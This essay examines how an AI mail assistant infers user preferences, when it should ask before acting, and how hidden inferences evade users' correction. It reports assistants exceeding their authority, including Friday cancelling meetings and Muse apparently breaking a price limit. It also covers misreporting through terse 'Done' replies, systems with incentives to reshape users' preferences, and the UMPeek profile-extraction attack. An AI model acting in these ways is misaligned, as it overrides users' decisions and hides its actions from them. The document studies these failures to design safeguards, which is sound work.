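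An assistant could easily become far too confident by treating twenty unread issues as twenty independent decisions. If it applied the figures 0.9 and 0.6 to each issue separately, the probability that the newsletter is unwanted would be above 99.9%. But a user who keeps a newsletter for reference makes that decision once, so each further unread issue adds very little evidence that it is unwanted.

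The assistant would learn much more if the user now searched for an issue from two years ago and opened it. Suppose the chance of this is 30% for someone who keeps the newsletter for reference and 2% for someone who doesn't want it. If those are the only two explanations, the probability that the newsletter is unwanted falls from 60% to about 9%.

If a user hasn't opened a former partner's messages in three years, that may not help an assistant estimate whether the user wants to keep them. If people who want to keep such messages are as likely to leave them unopened as people who want them gone, the assistant still has only its initial assumption about what people in general want.

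### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Watching a user for longer may not establish what they prefer. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning use a person's behaviour to infer their reward function, a score for how much they value each outcome. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the person always acts optimally. For instance, any behaviour is optimal for someone who is indifferent to every outcome. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for reward functions under which the observed behaviour scores much higher than the alternatives.

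More observations in different situations can remove much of this ambiguity, as long as the person really does act optimally. People make mistakes, though, and mistakes create a problem that more observation need not solve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The planner turns the person's wishes into behaviour and includes all their errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to work out both R and p. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner for which

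p(R) = π

A person's behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, depending on what mistakes they make in acting on them. Someone who ignores newsletters may dislike them and be acting sensibly. They may also love newsletters but always act against that preference, or have no preferences and ignore newsletters automatically.

It seems natural to prefer the simplest explanation and dismiss the perverse newsletter lover as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, a standard formal version of Occam's razor. By that measure, the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. A programmer can get from one to the other by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner, and the two signs cancel:

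(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The explanation that the person wants nothing is among the simplest. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe details such as how forgetful the person is and how strongly advertising affects them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this last claim a conjecture and support it only with informal arguments. The result about opposites is firmer, since it mainly requires a programming language in which a minus sign is short.

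An assistant that assumes nothing about how rational the user is has no safe choice. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Choices that users regret

People's behavior is imperfect evidence of what they want, because they often do things they later regret. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), model users of online media who have both impulsive and considered preferences. The platform sees only their engagement, such as what they click and how long they stay. Even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could not tell from engagement whether they were enjoying themselves or just found it hard to stop. A change that increased engagement might leave them worse off.

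Suppose a user opens every message from a clothes shop late at night, regrets half the purchases, and never reads the long science newsletter they subscribed to with good intentions. An assistant that learned from clicks would put the shop at the top of the inbox and the newsletter in the trash. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to fail.

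When a user's clicks conflict with what they would want on reflection, an assistant should not always side with the reflective wish. It would have to guess what that wish is, and a user who wants to spend an evening looking at coats may not want software to treat this as a lapse. If the user has said "stop showing me sales", the assistant can follow that. Without such an instruction, the possibility that the user will regret a click is a reason to treat it as weaker evidence of what they want.

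### Ordinary assumptions about people

Despite these results, people often work out each other's wishes correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and argue that people can do it because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Such assumptions cannot come from observed behaviour alone, so designers have to supply some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough for the rest to be learned from data.

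Realistic assumptions about what a person was able to do also help an assistant infer preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of evidence, from rewards and punishments to the state of a room, as choices from a set of options. A user who doesn't know about the unsubscribe link has not chosen to keep receiving a newsletter. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) simulated people with limited abilities, such as someone who wanted to steer around lava but could see only a short distance. A robot that assumed this person could have taken any route might conclude that they didn't mind the lava. Robots that allowed for such limits could work out what the person wanted even from poor attempts.

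Language models learn many ordinary assumptions from human writing, which is probably why they usually guess sensibly what a stranger means by "tidy". This general knowledge is least useful when people's preferences differ. Almost nobody wants expired supermarket offers, but some people burn old love letters and others keep them for life, so an assistant can't infer from general knowledge what a particular user would want done with them.

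### How well models infer and apply preferences

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested whether models could discover hidden preferences by asking questions. In one task, GPT-4o played a user with one to three preferences, such as avoiding spicy food, and answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The assistant could ask up to ten questions and succeeded if its answer satisfied every preference, as judged by GPT-4o. The researchers also tested summaries written to a user's taste and the guessing game Twenty Questions. Across four models, success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden details.

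The order of the questions made a difference. When the simulated user asked for restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked four questions about topics such as regional dishes and festivals before asking about diet.

An assistant that only watches an inbox has a harder task than these models did, because they could question a simulated user who had fixed preferences and answered truthfully. The models were small or old by the standards of 2026, so current assistants may well do better. Still, the models' success generally fell as the number of hidden preferences rose from one to three, and a real user has many more than three.

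Training can raise scores considerably, but it is not always clear what the scores measure. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 3,000 questions paired with user preferences, and had language models write and criticise the reasoning behind possible answers. In one example, a user is uncomfortable sharing their real-time location but wants to keep family informed. Li and colleagues treat suggesting a service that sends a location pin on arrival as a failure, because they think the user's deeper wish is for privacy and control. That reading is plausible, but some people who object to constant tracking would be happy with the pin.

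On one of the main accuracy measures for this set, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 23.0% to 84.7%. Prompting the untrained model to reason step by step raised it to 59.7%. The advantage of training looked much smaller when people rated conversations from a different dataset on a five-point scale, with the trained model averaging 3.92 and the step-by-step version 3.72.

An assistant may have a user's preference right and still apply it where it does not belong. A taste for jokes should not affect a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Researchers call this over-personalization. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave models several stored preferences, only some of which suited the task. When asked only which preferences applied, the models did well. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences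 on one benchmark. But when it had to write the response, it used them anyway. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, gave it a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10, where a higher score means more of the unsuitable preferences appear.

Jang and colleagues then had the models label each preference before writing the response. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the models followed a wrong label more often than they departed from a right one. Their labels were usually worse than when labelling was the whole task. Ministral 3 8B, for instance, rejected 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write a response.

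The models could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, as Jang and colleagues showed by recovering the distinction from the models' internal states. They also measured a decision score that compares the probabilities the model gives to "apply" and "suppress". Just telling the model that it would have to write a response shifted the score towards "apply" for all preferences, but largely preserved the difference between suitable and unsuitable ones. Giving models more room to reason did not eliminate the leakage of unsuitable preferences into responses. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score reduced leakage, with little loss in the use of suitable preferences. Making the models label the preferences first also reduced leakage in every combination, for example from 9.44 to 1.83 for Gemma.

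These experiments involved open models writing text, not assistants with access to a mailbox. If the same bias affects tool calls, a model might correctly say that a user's habit of deleting newsletters has no bearing on personal letters, but still delete the letters when told to tidy up. Developers could guard against this by asking the model separately, without mentioning the task, whether the habit applies to the letters, and blocking the deletion if it says no.

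### Predicting the answer to a permission prompt

An assistant could also predict how the user would answer a permission prompt without inferring the preferences behind the answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. In each scenario, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a Social Security number with a tax program. They could choose to always share, never share, or share or refuse just this time and be asked again.

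The researchers then built a predictor. It gave a language model each participant's earlier answers, along with their age group, education, gender, and attitudes to privacy and AI. It also used collaborative filtering to add predictions based on participants with similar answers. In a test on 7,563 decisions from 181 people, it was right 85.1% of the time.

Without any of the participant's earlier answers, the predictor was 66.9% accurate. Always predicting "allow" would have been 69.3% accurate, because 5,244 of the decisions were permissions, but it would have missed every refusal. The predictor without history correctly identified about 69% of refusals. Adding answers from one to four earlier scenarios raised its overall accuracy to 77.7%.

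The predictor was right 94.4% of the time on its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. An assistant that acted only on those predictions would still have to ask the user about the other three-quarters.

These figures all leave out the most common kind of answer. Wu and colleagues scored only "always share" and "never share", presumably because these gave the clearest preferences to learn. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, and wanted the assistant to ask again next time for the remaining 55% or so. The predictor's accuracy therefore applies only to cases in which people had said they did not need to be asked again.

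The predictor's errors were also unevenly spread across participants. It made no mistakes for 12.7% of them, but averaged 69.7% accuracy for the fifth it predicted worst. It was right only 49% of the time for one participant, who generally shared data about travel and health but not about finance or shopping. People whose answers depend heavily on the subject are hard to predict, and they may be the people who think hardest about each request.

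A correct prediction can also reproduce a user's mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed certain data, they allowed it access about 78% of the time. A predictor that learns from those answers may share unnecessary data and still count as accurate.

### Acting on a predicted yes

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but their consequences differ. A wrong refusal means the user has to step in or wait, while a wrong permission gives a company data that the user wanted to keep from it. The overall figures imply about 780 wrong refusals and 350 wrong permissions, all of the latter in cases where the participant had chosen "never share". About one in fourteen of the predictor's permissions was wrong.

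How much a wrong prediction matters depends on whether someone can undo the resulting action. An assistant that makes ten high-confidence predictions a day and is right 94.4% of the time will make about 200 mistakes a year. The user can reverse any that matter if the assistant is only archiving newsletters, but not if it is disclosing personal data. Wu and colleagues sensibly want users to be able to revoke permissions and give feedback, but revoking a permission does not take back a passport number already shared with a company. Their scenarios also covered only data sharing, so the results do not show how well a similar predictor would handle deletions.

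Greater accuracy would reduce the harm, but a predicted yes is still only hypothetical consent. Asking also gives the user information. Someone who reads "Share your Social Security number with the tax program?" may say yes, but may also wonder why the program needs it or remember that an accountant has already filed the return. The predictor has only earlier answers and general facts about the user, so it cannot account for a thought that the question would have prompted. The user may also have changed, as in Wu and colleagues' example of someone who no longer trusts a company they used to trust.

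Acting on a predicted refusal is safer than acting on a predicted permission, because an assistant needs no permission to hold back or ask. If it asked the user whenever it predicted a refusal, the 780 wrongly predicted refusals would lead to unnecessary questions. In the 350 cases where it wrongly predicted permission, it would still act without giving the user a chance to say no.

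## Inferences the user cannot see or correct

A user who had no chance to refuse beforehand can still object afterwards, but only if they find out what the assistant inferred. Researchers usually use "hidden preferences" to mean preferences hidden from the assistant, such as the simulated diner's dislike of spicy food, which the model had to discover by asking. A hidden inference, by contrast, is an inferred preference that guides the assistant but that the user cannot see or correct. For example, an assistant might conclude that the user no longer cares about a former partner's messages and act on this without telling the user.

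Whether the user can see an inference is separate from whether it is correct. When an assistant says "I assumed you don't want these old letters", the assumption may be badly mistaken, but the user can correct it in a few seconds.

### Inferences that appear in no message

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses "user model" to mean the information about a user that software assembles to guide an assistant's decisions. It may be a few readable notes, or it may be a set of numbers with no text for the user to read or delete. One design, for example, compresses fifty events from a user's history into sixteen embeddings.

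Even if the user can read the assistant's stored notes, the assistant may not say when it acts on one. Suppose the note "not interested in old personal mail" leads the assistant to include the former partner's letters among 412 messages it moves to the trash. Its reply, "Done, your inbox is tidy", doesn't mention the note. Omissions are even harder to notice. If the assistant leaves a message out of a morning briefing because of the same note, the user sees only a slightly shorter briefing.

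Users rarely ask for the notes that assistants keep about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people and detected no request to remember anything in 96% of cases. The study searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so it may have missed requests phrased differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36%, for 7,051 memory updates. About half of the entries in the first study recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Most, 84%, were directly grounded in what the user had said. OpenAI lets users review and delete these entries, but someone who never asked for an entry has little reason to look for it.

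### Working backwards from behaviour

Li and colleagues tested whether an outsider could reconstruct a hidden user model by watching what the assistant does. The outsider might be a business contact or service provider that deals with the assistant. They have no access to the user's account and can send only ordinary requests, not questions about the assistant's memory.

Their program, UMPeek, looks for choices the assistant makes that the request left open. If a request for a restaurant doesn't mention diet and the assistant recommends vegetarian places, the user model may contain a vegetarian preference. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then changes the task, for example by asking the assistant to arrange catering. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy one contradicts it unless the request specified meat. UMPeek accepts a claim only if it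 rests on a visible choice and no later choice contradicts it. A preference merely implied by one recommendation needs further support.

UMPeek scored 0.619 across four sets of test tasks and three memory systems, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false claims. The best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100. Much of the gain came from choosing good questions. In a smaller balanced sample, UMPeek scored 0.651 with about fifteen follow-up requests, while a fixed list of about the same length scored 0.281. The text of the first answer alone scored 0.003. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, UMPeek averaged 0.500 with at most three requests, compared with 0.180 for the best competing method.

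These scores do not show how much of a real person's profile a stranger could recover, because the user histories were synthetic or came from benchmark datasets. The commercial tests covered only twenty items per service, and the researchers had first confirmed that the service had retained each one. More than a third of UMPeek's claims in the balanced sample were wrong. But the study does show that hiding a user model does not keep it private. Of the three defences Li and colleagues tried, the one that reduced recovery most withheld choices that personal information had changed. This made the assistant less useful, because those choices were the personalisation.

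Stored information can also reach outsiders more directly. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of memory in five AI products, used prompts meant to draw out stored details while Gemini was sending email. In 31.9% of cases, the recipient got a detail that had not come up in the conversation.

A user could in principle run an experiment like UMPeek's on their own assistant, but few people will send fifteen carefully chosen requests to find out what it has inferred about them. The method also depends on seeing the assistant's choices. A user can see a restaurant recommendation, but can't examine a choice the assistant made about their letters if they don't know that any have gone.

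### Fifty mistakes and five complaints

Suppose an assistant deletes 1,000 messages without asking, and the user wanted to keep 50 of them. The user notices 5 of these mistakes and complains. If the assistant counts every other deletion as correct, it records an accuracy of 995 out of 1,000, or 99.5%. The true figure is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. In general,

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors the user notices

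so here 5% × 10% = 0.5%. The assistant's record can improve because it makes fewer mistakes or because the user notices fewer of them. A version that wrongly deleted 100 messages, of which the user noticed only 2, would record 99.8%. A company that compared the two versions by counting complaints would choose the one that made twice as many mistakes.

The other 45 mistakes do further damage if the assistant learns from its record, because it treats them as examples of mail the user doesn't want. The opposite mistake is much easier to see, because the user will probably come across an unwanted newsletter left in the inbox and delete it. Suppose the assistant makes 50 mistakes of each kind and the user notices 90% of the second kind. The assistant then receives 45 corrections for deleting too little and only 5 for deleting too much, so it will gradually become too willing to delete.

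Researchers have studied this problem in other settings for decades. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, a 2026 paper on predicting recovery after brain injury, calls it the selective labels problem, in which people see an outcome only if an earlier decision allowed it to happen. For example, a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only after granting it. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) gives an example closer to the inbox, a spam filter whose users never check the mail it marks as spam. Theorists call a version of the problem "apple tasting" because someone who throws an apple away never learns whether it was rotten (*Apple Tasting*, 2023).

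More data of the same kind may not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* using a very small example, which can be pictured as lending. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's model favours a group of one in ten applicants and rejects the rest. One number, which cannot go below zero, sets how strongly the model favours that group. The lender sees repayments only from the favoured group, so each one seems to confirm the model, and retraining pushes the number as high as it can go. Retraining on data from all applicants would have set the number to zero, and the lender would have accepted everyone.

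Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the decision-maker should assume the worst about the cases it cannot see, within limits it has good reason to believe. In the inbox example, the user's silence about 995 deletions is weak evidence that they were correct. With no other information, the assistant's accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 99.5%. A developer can narrow this range by showing the user some of the deleted messages.

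### When the user stops caring

Suppose an assistant starts leaving a former partner's messages out of search results and briefings because the user never opens them. If the user then goes another year without opening one, that is no longer evidence of what the user wants, because the assistant's own filter has kept the messages out of view.

The user's preference may also actually change. After three years without seeing the name, the user may feel nothing about the messages and tell the assistant to delete them. If the user had come across one now and then, they might have wanted to keep them. In that case, the assistant caused the indifference that it now cites as a reason to delete them.

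Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when designers treat preferences as fixed although the system can change them. They represent a person's state of mind at time t as θₜ, and let the program's actions affect it. A program that maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment then maximises

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

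where R_θₜ is how the person, in that state of mind, rates taking action aₜ in situation sₜ and ending up in sₜ₊₁. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them if he came to believe in them. The first one he sees scores −100. It also converts him, so each later one scores +100. From the third step on, converting Bob pays off, and a program that plans that far ahead will do it.

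If the program instead rates everything by Bob's original preferences, it has no reason to convert him. But if Bob believed in conspiracy theories at the start, the same rule would have the program keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each can either reward unwanted influence or make the program so cautious that it often does nothing. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they show that such incentives can exist but not how common they are. A mail assistant trained to reduce complaints could have an incentive to change what its users care about, because people don't complain about losing messages they have stopped caring about.

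One objection is that all help influences people. A tutor may change what a student likes to read, and a reminder to ring one's mother may improve the relationship. Carroll and colleagues agree, and say that influence is the main purpose of some products, such as therapy chatbots. They also point out that the mathematics of Bob's case can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. So an assistant is not at fault merely because it changed what the user wants. A user who asks it to hide a former partner's messages may want help to stop caring. But if the assistant hides them because of its own inference, the user has not chosen to be influenced and may not know that it is happening.

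Another objection is that there is no neutral baseline. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, but it is unclear what doing nothing means in an inbox. Even showing the newest mail first makes a message from three years ago harder to find. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline can be hard to define, and think this calls for more caution. The objection makes it hard to say how much an assistant has influenced someone overall, but a developer doesn't need a neutral baseline to decide whether to remove old letters from search results. If the letters stay, the user may come across them and remember that they matter.

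Carroll and colleagues also suggest a cautious test. An assistant's action passes if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Deleting the former partner's messages fails, because a user who still cared about them would want them kept. Archiving newsletters probably passes. Often only doing nothing passes, so the test is too strict for most of an assistant's work. But leaving a dozen old letters alone does the user almost no harm.

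### Letting users inspect and correct inferences

The obvious remedy is a page where users can read and change what the assistant has stored. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes requiring one and having regulators stop developers from hiding it deep in a settings menu. Anthropic's apps already let users edit memories, but OpenAI's dots do not.

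A memory page can also be incomplete. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues entered conversations containing 83 personal details about each of two invented people into free accounts on five products. They then deleted the chat history and compared each product's memory page with its answers to questions. ChatGPT's page showed 39.8% of the details, but the page and answers together showed that it had kept 80.7%. Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none, although the products had kept 33.7% and 39.8%. Claude's page came closest to showing everything it had kept, with 25.3% on the page and 31.3% kept. The invented users had stated all of these details. Inferences would be harder to audit, because a user cannot ask about a conclusion they don't know the assistant has drawn.

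Deletion worked better in some products than others. Two days after the researchers deleted both the chats and the memories, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Puzzlingly, Copilot still gave the detail 23.8% of the time after ordinary conversations but only 1.9% of the time after conversations with pasted instructions like "remember this", even though it had stored more from the conversations with pasted instructions. The test used only two invented people, so one failed deletion might explain the difference, and the exact percentages deserve little weight.

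Deleting an inferred preference may achieve little if the software keeps the evidence behind it. An assistant that inferred indifference from unopened mail can infer it again from the same mail. To make a correction last, the software should store it as an instruction, such as "keep personal letters", and rank it above anything it infers.

There is little evidence that users check what an assistant has inferred about them, and most of it comes from small studies. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) did not know that tools for managing memory existed. Users who do know want different things. In interviews with users of AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and another wanted to mark memories as wrong or outdated. A third asked for something iced on a hot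 day, and the companion warned against cold things because of an outdated stored preference. That user learned about the preference because the companion mentioned it, but an assistant that deletes mail without telling the user gives no such clue.

Giving a reason with each action would reach users who never open a memory page. If a notice that the assistant has moved twelve letters to the trash adds "because you haven't opened them in three years", the user knows which inference to dispute. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends separating what users said from what the system inferred, and linking each response to the memories the software retrieved for it. Using these links is better than relying on the model's own explanation, but a retrieved memory may have had no effect on the action. A developer could check by running the request with and without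 the memory and comparing the results, much as the most effective defence against UMPeek did. That would roughly double the computation, so it makes most sense before deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

An activity log records what the assistant did. Few people will read a 412-line log, but it helps a user who already suspects a mistake. It doesn't help much with messages the assistant left out of a briefing, unless the log also lists omissions.

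Periodic review takes less effort from the user. If the assistant showed a random 100 of its 1,000 deletions, about 5 would be messages the user wanted. A user who found 5 could conclude that the true error rate was probably between 2% and 11%, which is enough to reject the recorded 0.5%. But a random sample can easily miss a few important letters. Twenty messages drawn at random from the 412 would include at least one from the former partner only about 45% of the time. Grouping the deletions by sender, with people listed before companies, would put all twelve of the former partner's letters on one line near the top.

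Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, users can also find out what a company has stored by demanding a copy of their personal data. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues obtained their ChatGPT histories this way. A copy is less useful if the user model is a list of numbers. Users can also have inaccurate data corrected, but this right works better for facts than for guesses. A user can prove that a date of birth is wrong, but can only assert that an inference such as "not interested in old personal mail" is wrong. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose all the information about a user that can influence an assistant's later behaviour. Even then, a company normally has a month to answer a request, and the letters may have been deleted from the trash by that time.

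## When asking is worth the interruption

An assistant that asks before it acts lets the user correct a wrong inference before it does harm, but every question interrupts the user. Designers of mail assistants have been weighing the benefit against the interruption since the early 1990s.

### Thresholds for suggesting and acting

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a mail assistant from MIT that learned by watching its user. Each time the user dealt with a message, the program stored the user's action and features of the message, such as its sender and the words in its subject line. When a new message arrived, the program found the most similar stored messages, for example the closest five, and predicted the action they best supported. It also calculated a confidence level, which was higher when those messages agreed on the action and strongly resembled the new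 one.

The user set two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. The assistant suggested an action when its confidence passed the lower "tell-me" threshold, and the user could accept the suggestion or do something else. When its confidence passed the higher "do-it" threshold, the assistant acted without asking and listed the action in a report that the user could read at any time. Maes and Kozierok suggested higher do-it thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse. For example, a user could let the assistant file mailing-list messages at moderate confidence but require near certainty before it deleted anything.

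It was hard for users to know where to set the thresholds, because the confidence level measured how closely past cases matched the present one, not how often the assistant was right. With the do-it threshold at 0.9, the error rate might have been much higher or lower than 10%.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research shows how to derive the thresholds by weighing benefits against drawbacks. He describes LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings mentioned in their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

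Each choice has a different value depending on whether the user wants help. Opening the calendar is the best choice if the user wants it and the worst if they don't. Asking usually falls between acting and doing nothing in both cases. Horvitz calculated the expected utility of each choice by weighting its two values by the probability that the user does or doesn't want help. This gives two probability thresholds, one above which asking is better than doing nothing and a higher one above which acting is better than asking. LookOut users could enter their own values for the outcomes or just set the two thresholds. Lecture slides by Mutlu still present the paper as the foundational framework for software that acts on its own initiative.

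Horvitz also reasoned that an unwanted calendar window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for opening it should be higher then. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users took longer to want it. When it could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Doing less is often a good alternative to asking. An assistant that is unsure whether to delete a newsletter, for example, can archive it instead.

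### When nobody answers

Electric Elves, a system that researchers at the University of Southern California were running by about 2000, gave each member of a research group an assistant called Friday. It rescheduled meetings for users who were running late, ordered their lunch and volunteered them to give presentations. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) report that the first version learned from its user's answers what they preferred and which decisions they wanted to leave to Friday. If it had learned to ask about a decision, it waited indefinitely for the answer, which could leave the user's colleagues sitting in a meeting room, not knowing whether the user was coming.

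The researchers tried to fix this by having Friday decide if the user did not answer within five minutes. When they ran this version around the clock, one user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give and cancelled a meeting with the division director. In both cases it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another user's Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because a rule it had learned made each delay correct on its own.

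If the user didn't answer Friday's question within five minutes, Friday took this as permission to decide. But it had asked because the decision was the user's, and it still didn't know what the user wanted. By contrast, if the user ignored LookOut's question, the question disappeared and LookOut did nothing.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with what they call transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no answer, and decide for itself only if there is still none. To compare strategies, the researchers calculated the expected utility of each:

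EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the harm done by waiting until then. Postponing the meeting also does some harm, but it slows the growth of W and gives the user more time to answer. Because Friday now planned several steps ahead, it could choose one long delay over fifty short ones. Users could also forbid or require particular actions, regardless of the calculation. Scerri and colleagues say that the new version made thousands of consistently sensible decisions over several months, though they were judging their own system and were among its users.

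For old email, W is close to zero because nobody is held up while the assistant waits for an answer about a former partner's messages. The best strategy is therefore to ask once and leave the messages alone until the user answers, even if that takes weeks.

### Direct control or delegation

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doubted that software should guess what users want at all. He had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people see the objects they are working on, act on them directly and can quickly reverse each step. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he was sceptical that software could easily determine what users intend. If it makes a surprising change, users have to stop and work out what happened, and they may become anxious about what it will do next. Asking first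 helps, he said, but the question can still disrupt their thinking. He also complained that advocates of such software avoided the issue of who is responsible when it fails.

Maes argued that people have too much to do to keep control of everything. In a 1994 article quoted in Brandeis University's *Agents*, she objected that direct manipulation requires users to start every task and monitor every event themselves. She accepted the drawback of delegating, telling *Wired* in 1995 that a task given to someone else "will never be done quite the way you want" (quoted in Elon University's *We never will get 100 percent accuracy*).

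Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated the matter in public in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* and agreed on a good deal. Maes said that users must be able to understand the software and take back control from it, and that delegation does not replace a good interface. She compared delegating to taking a car to a mechanic. She wouldn't want to repair the engine herself even if it had a perfect interface for repairs. Shneiderman welcomed automation that made people more productive, provided they stayed in control and responsible for the result.

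Maes also told the audience that she worked on applications in which "if there is an error it is not very costly", such as recommending web pages. That greatly limits how far her argument applies to the assistants of 2026, which can delete mail and spend money. One of her group's projects did involve money, but within limits set by the user. A seller could tell the program to ask $12 for a second-hand CD and accept no less than $9. Muse apparently broke a limit of this kind when selling for Robb. Maes remains optimistic about assistants, but in MIT Media Lab's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* she calls some engineers who build them "extremely naive" about how people interact with them.

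Shneiderman's objection is strong where a good display makes the task easy. If the mail program groups old messages by sender, a user can archive four hundred newsletters in a minute or two and see which ones are being removed from the inbox. The objection is weaker for work that arrives at all hours or that the user would never get round to. The two approaches also work well together, because a user who can see the messages grouped by sender can answer an assistant's question about them faster and with fewer mistakes.

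### The break-even probability

A simplified version of Horvitz's calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, b the benefit if they do, L the loss if they don't, and c the cost of asking. Assume for now that the user always answers, and answers correctly. The expected values are:

- acting: pb − (1 − p)L
- asking: pb − c
- doing nothing: 0

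Asking secures the same benefit as acting and avoids the loss, but costs c. So acting is better than asking only if the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the cost of the question, (1 − p)L < c, which means

p > 1 − c/L

If we measure losses in units of one question, c = 1. In the earlier example, where the message is worth 1,000 and the user usually recovers it in time, mistakenly moving it to the trash is a loss of about 55, so the threshold is 1 − 1/55, or about 0.982. Permanently deleting it by mistake is a loss of the full 1,000, so the threshold is 0.999. An assistant that is right 99% of the time could therefore move the message to the trash without asking, but should ask before deleting it permanently.

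Asking also has to be better than doing nothing, which requires pb > c. Questions about a single old message will often fail this test, because having one message fewer is worth less to most people than not being interrupted. That is no argument for acting. If a question is not worthwhile, the remaining choice is between acting and leaving the message alone, and acting is better only if

p > L/(b + L)

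With b = 0.5 and L = 55, this threshold is about 0.991, so the assistant should leave the message where it is unless it is very sure.

The same formula applies when the assistant has asked and the user hasn't answered. Suppose the web address expires at midnight while the user is on a flight. If losing the address would cost the user €500 and an unwanted renewal would waste €15, a wanted renewal has a net benefit of €485, and the threshold is 15/500, or 0.03. Paying is therefore the better choice even if there is only a small chance that the user wants the address. For the former partner's messages, the harm from mistakenly moving them to the trash is about 950, because the user is so unlikely to notice in time. If a tidier inbox is worth 1, the threshold is about 0.999, so the assistant should do nothing unless the user replies.

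When a mistake does no more harm than a question, asking is never better than acting. Suppose that deleting an unwanted newsletter has a value of 1, while losing a wanted one and being interrupted by a question each have a value of −1. If the assistant infers from twenty unread issues that the newsletter has a 0.6 probability of being unwanted, deleting it has an expected value of 0.2 and asking about it has an expected value of −0.4. On this calculation the assistant should delete it, despite being wrong 40% of the time. That error rate is acceptable because very little is at stake in one newsletter.

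### Two hundred small risks

Small risks add up when an assistant repeats an action. At p = 0.99, one move to the trash has an expected loss of 0.01 × 55 = 0.55, which is less than the loss from asking a question. But 200 such moves have an expected loss of 110, so one question about the whole batch is worth asking, even if reading the list is a loss of 50 for the user.

An assistant that applies the rule to each message separately could go through an entire mailbox without ever asking, because each message passes on its own. Developers should therefore apply the rule to the whole job, even if the assistant has split it into smaller steps.

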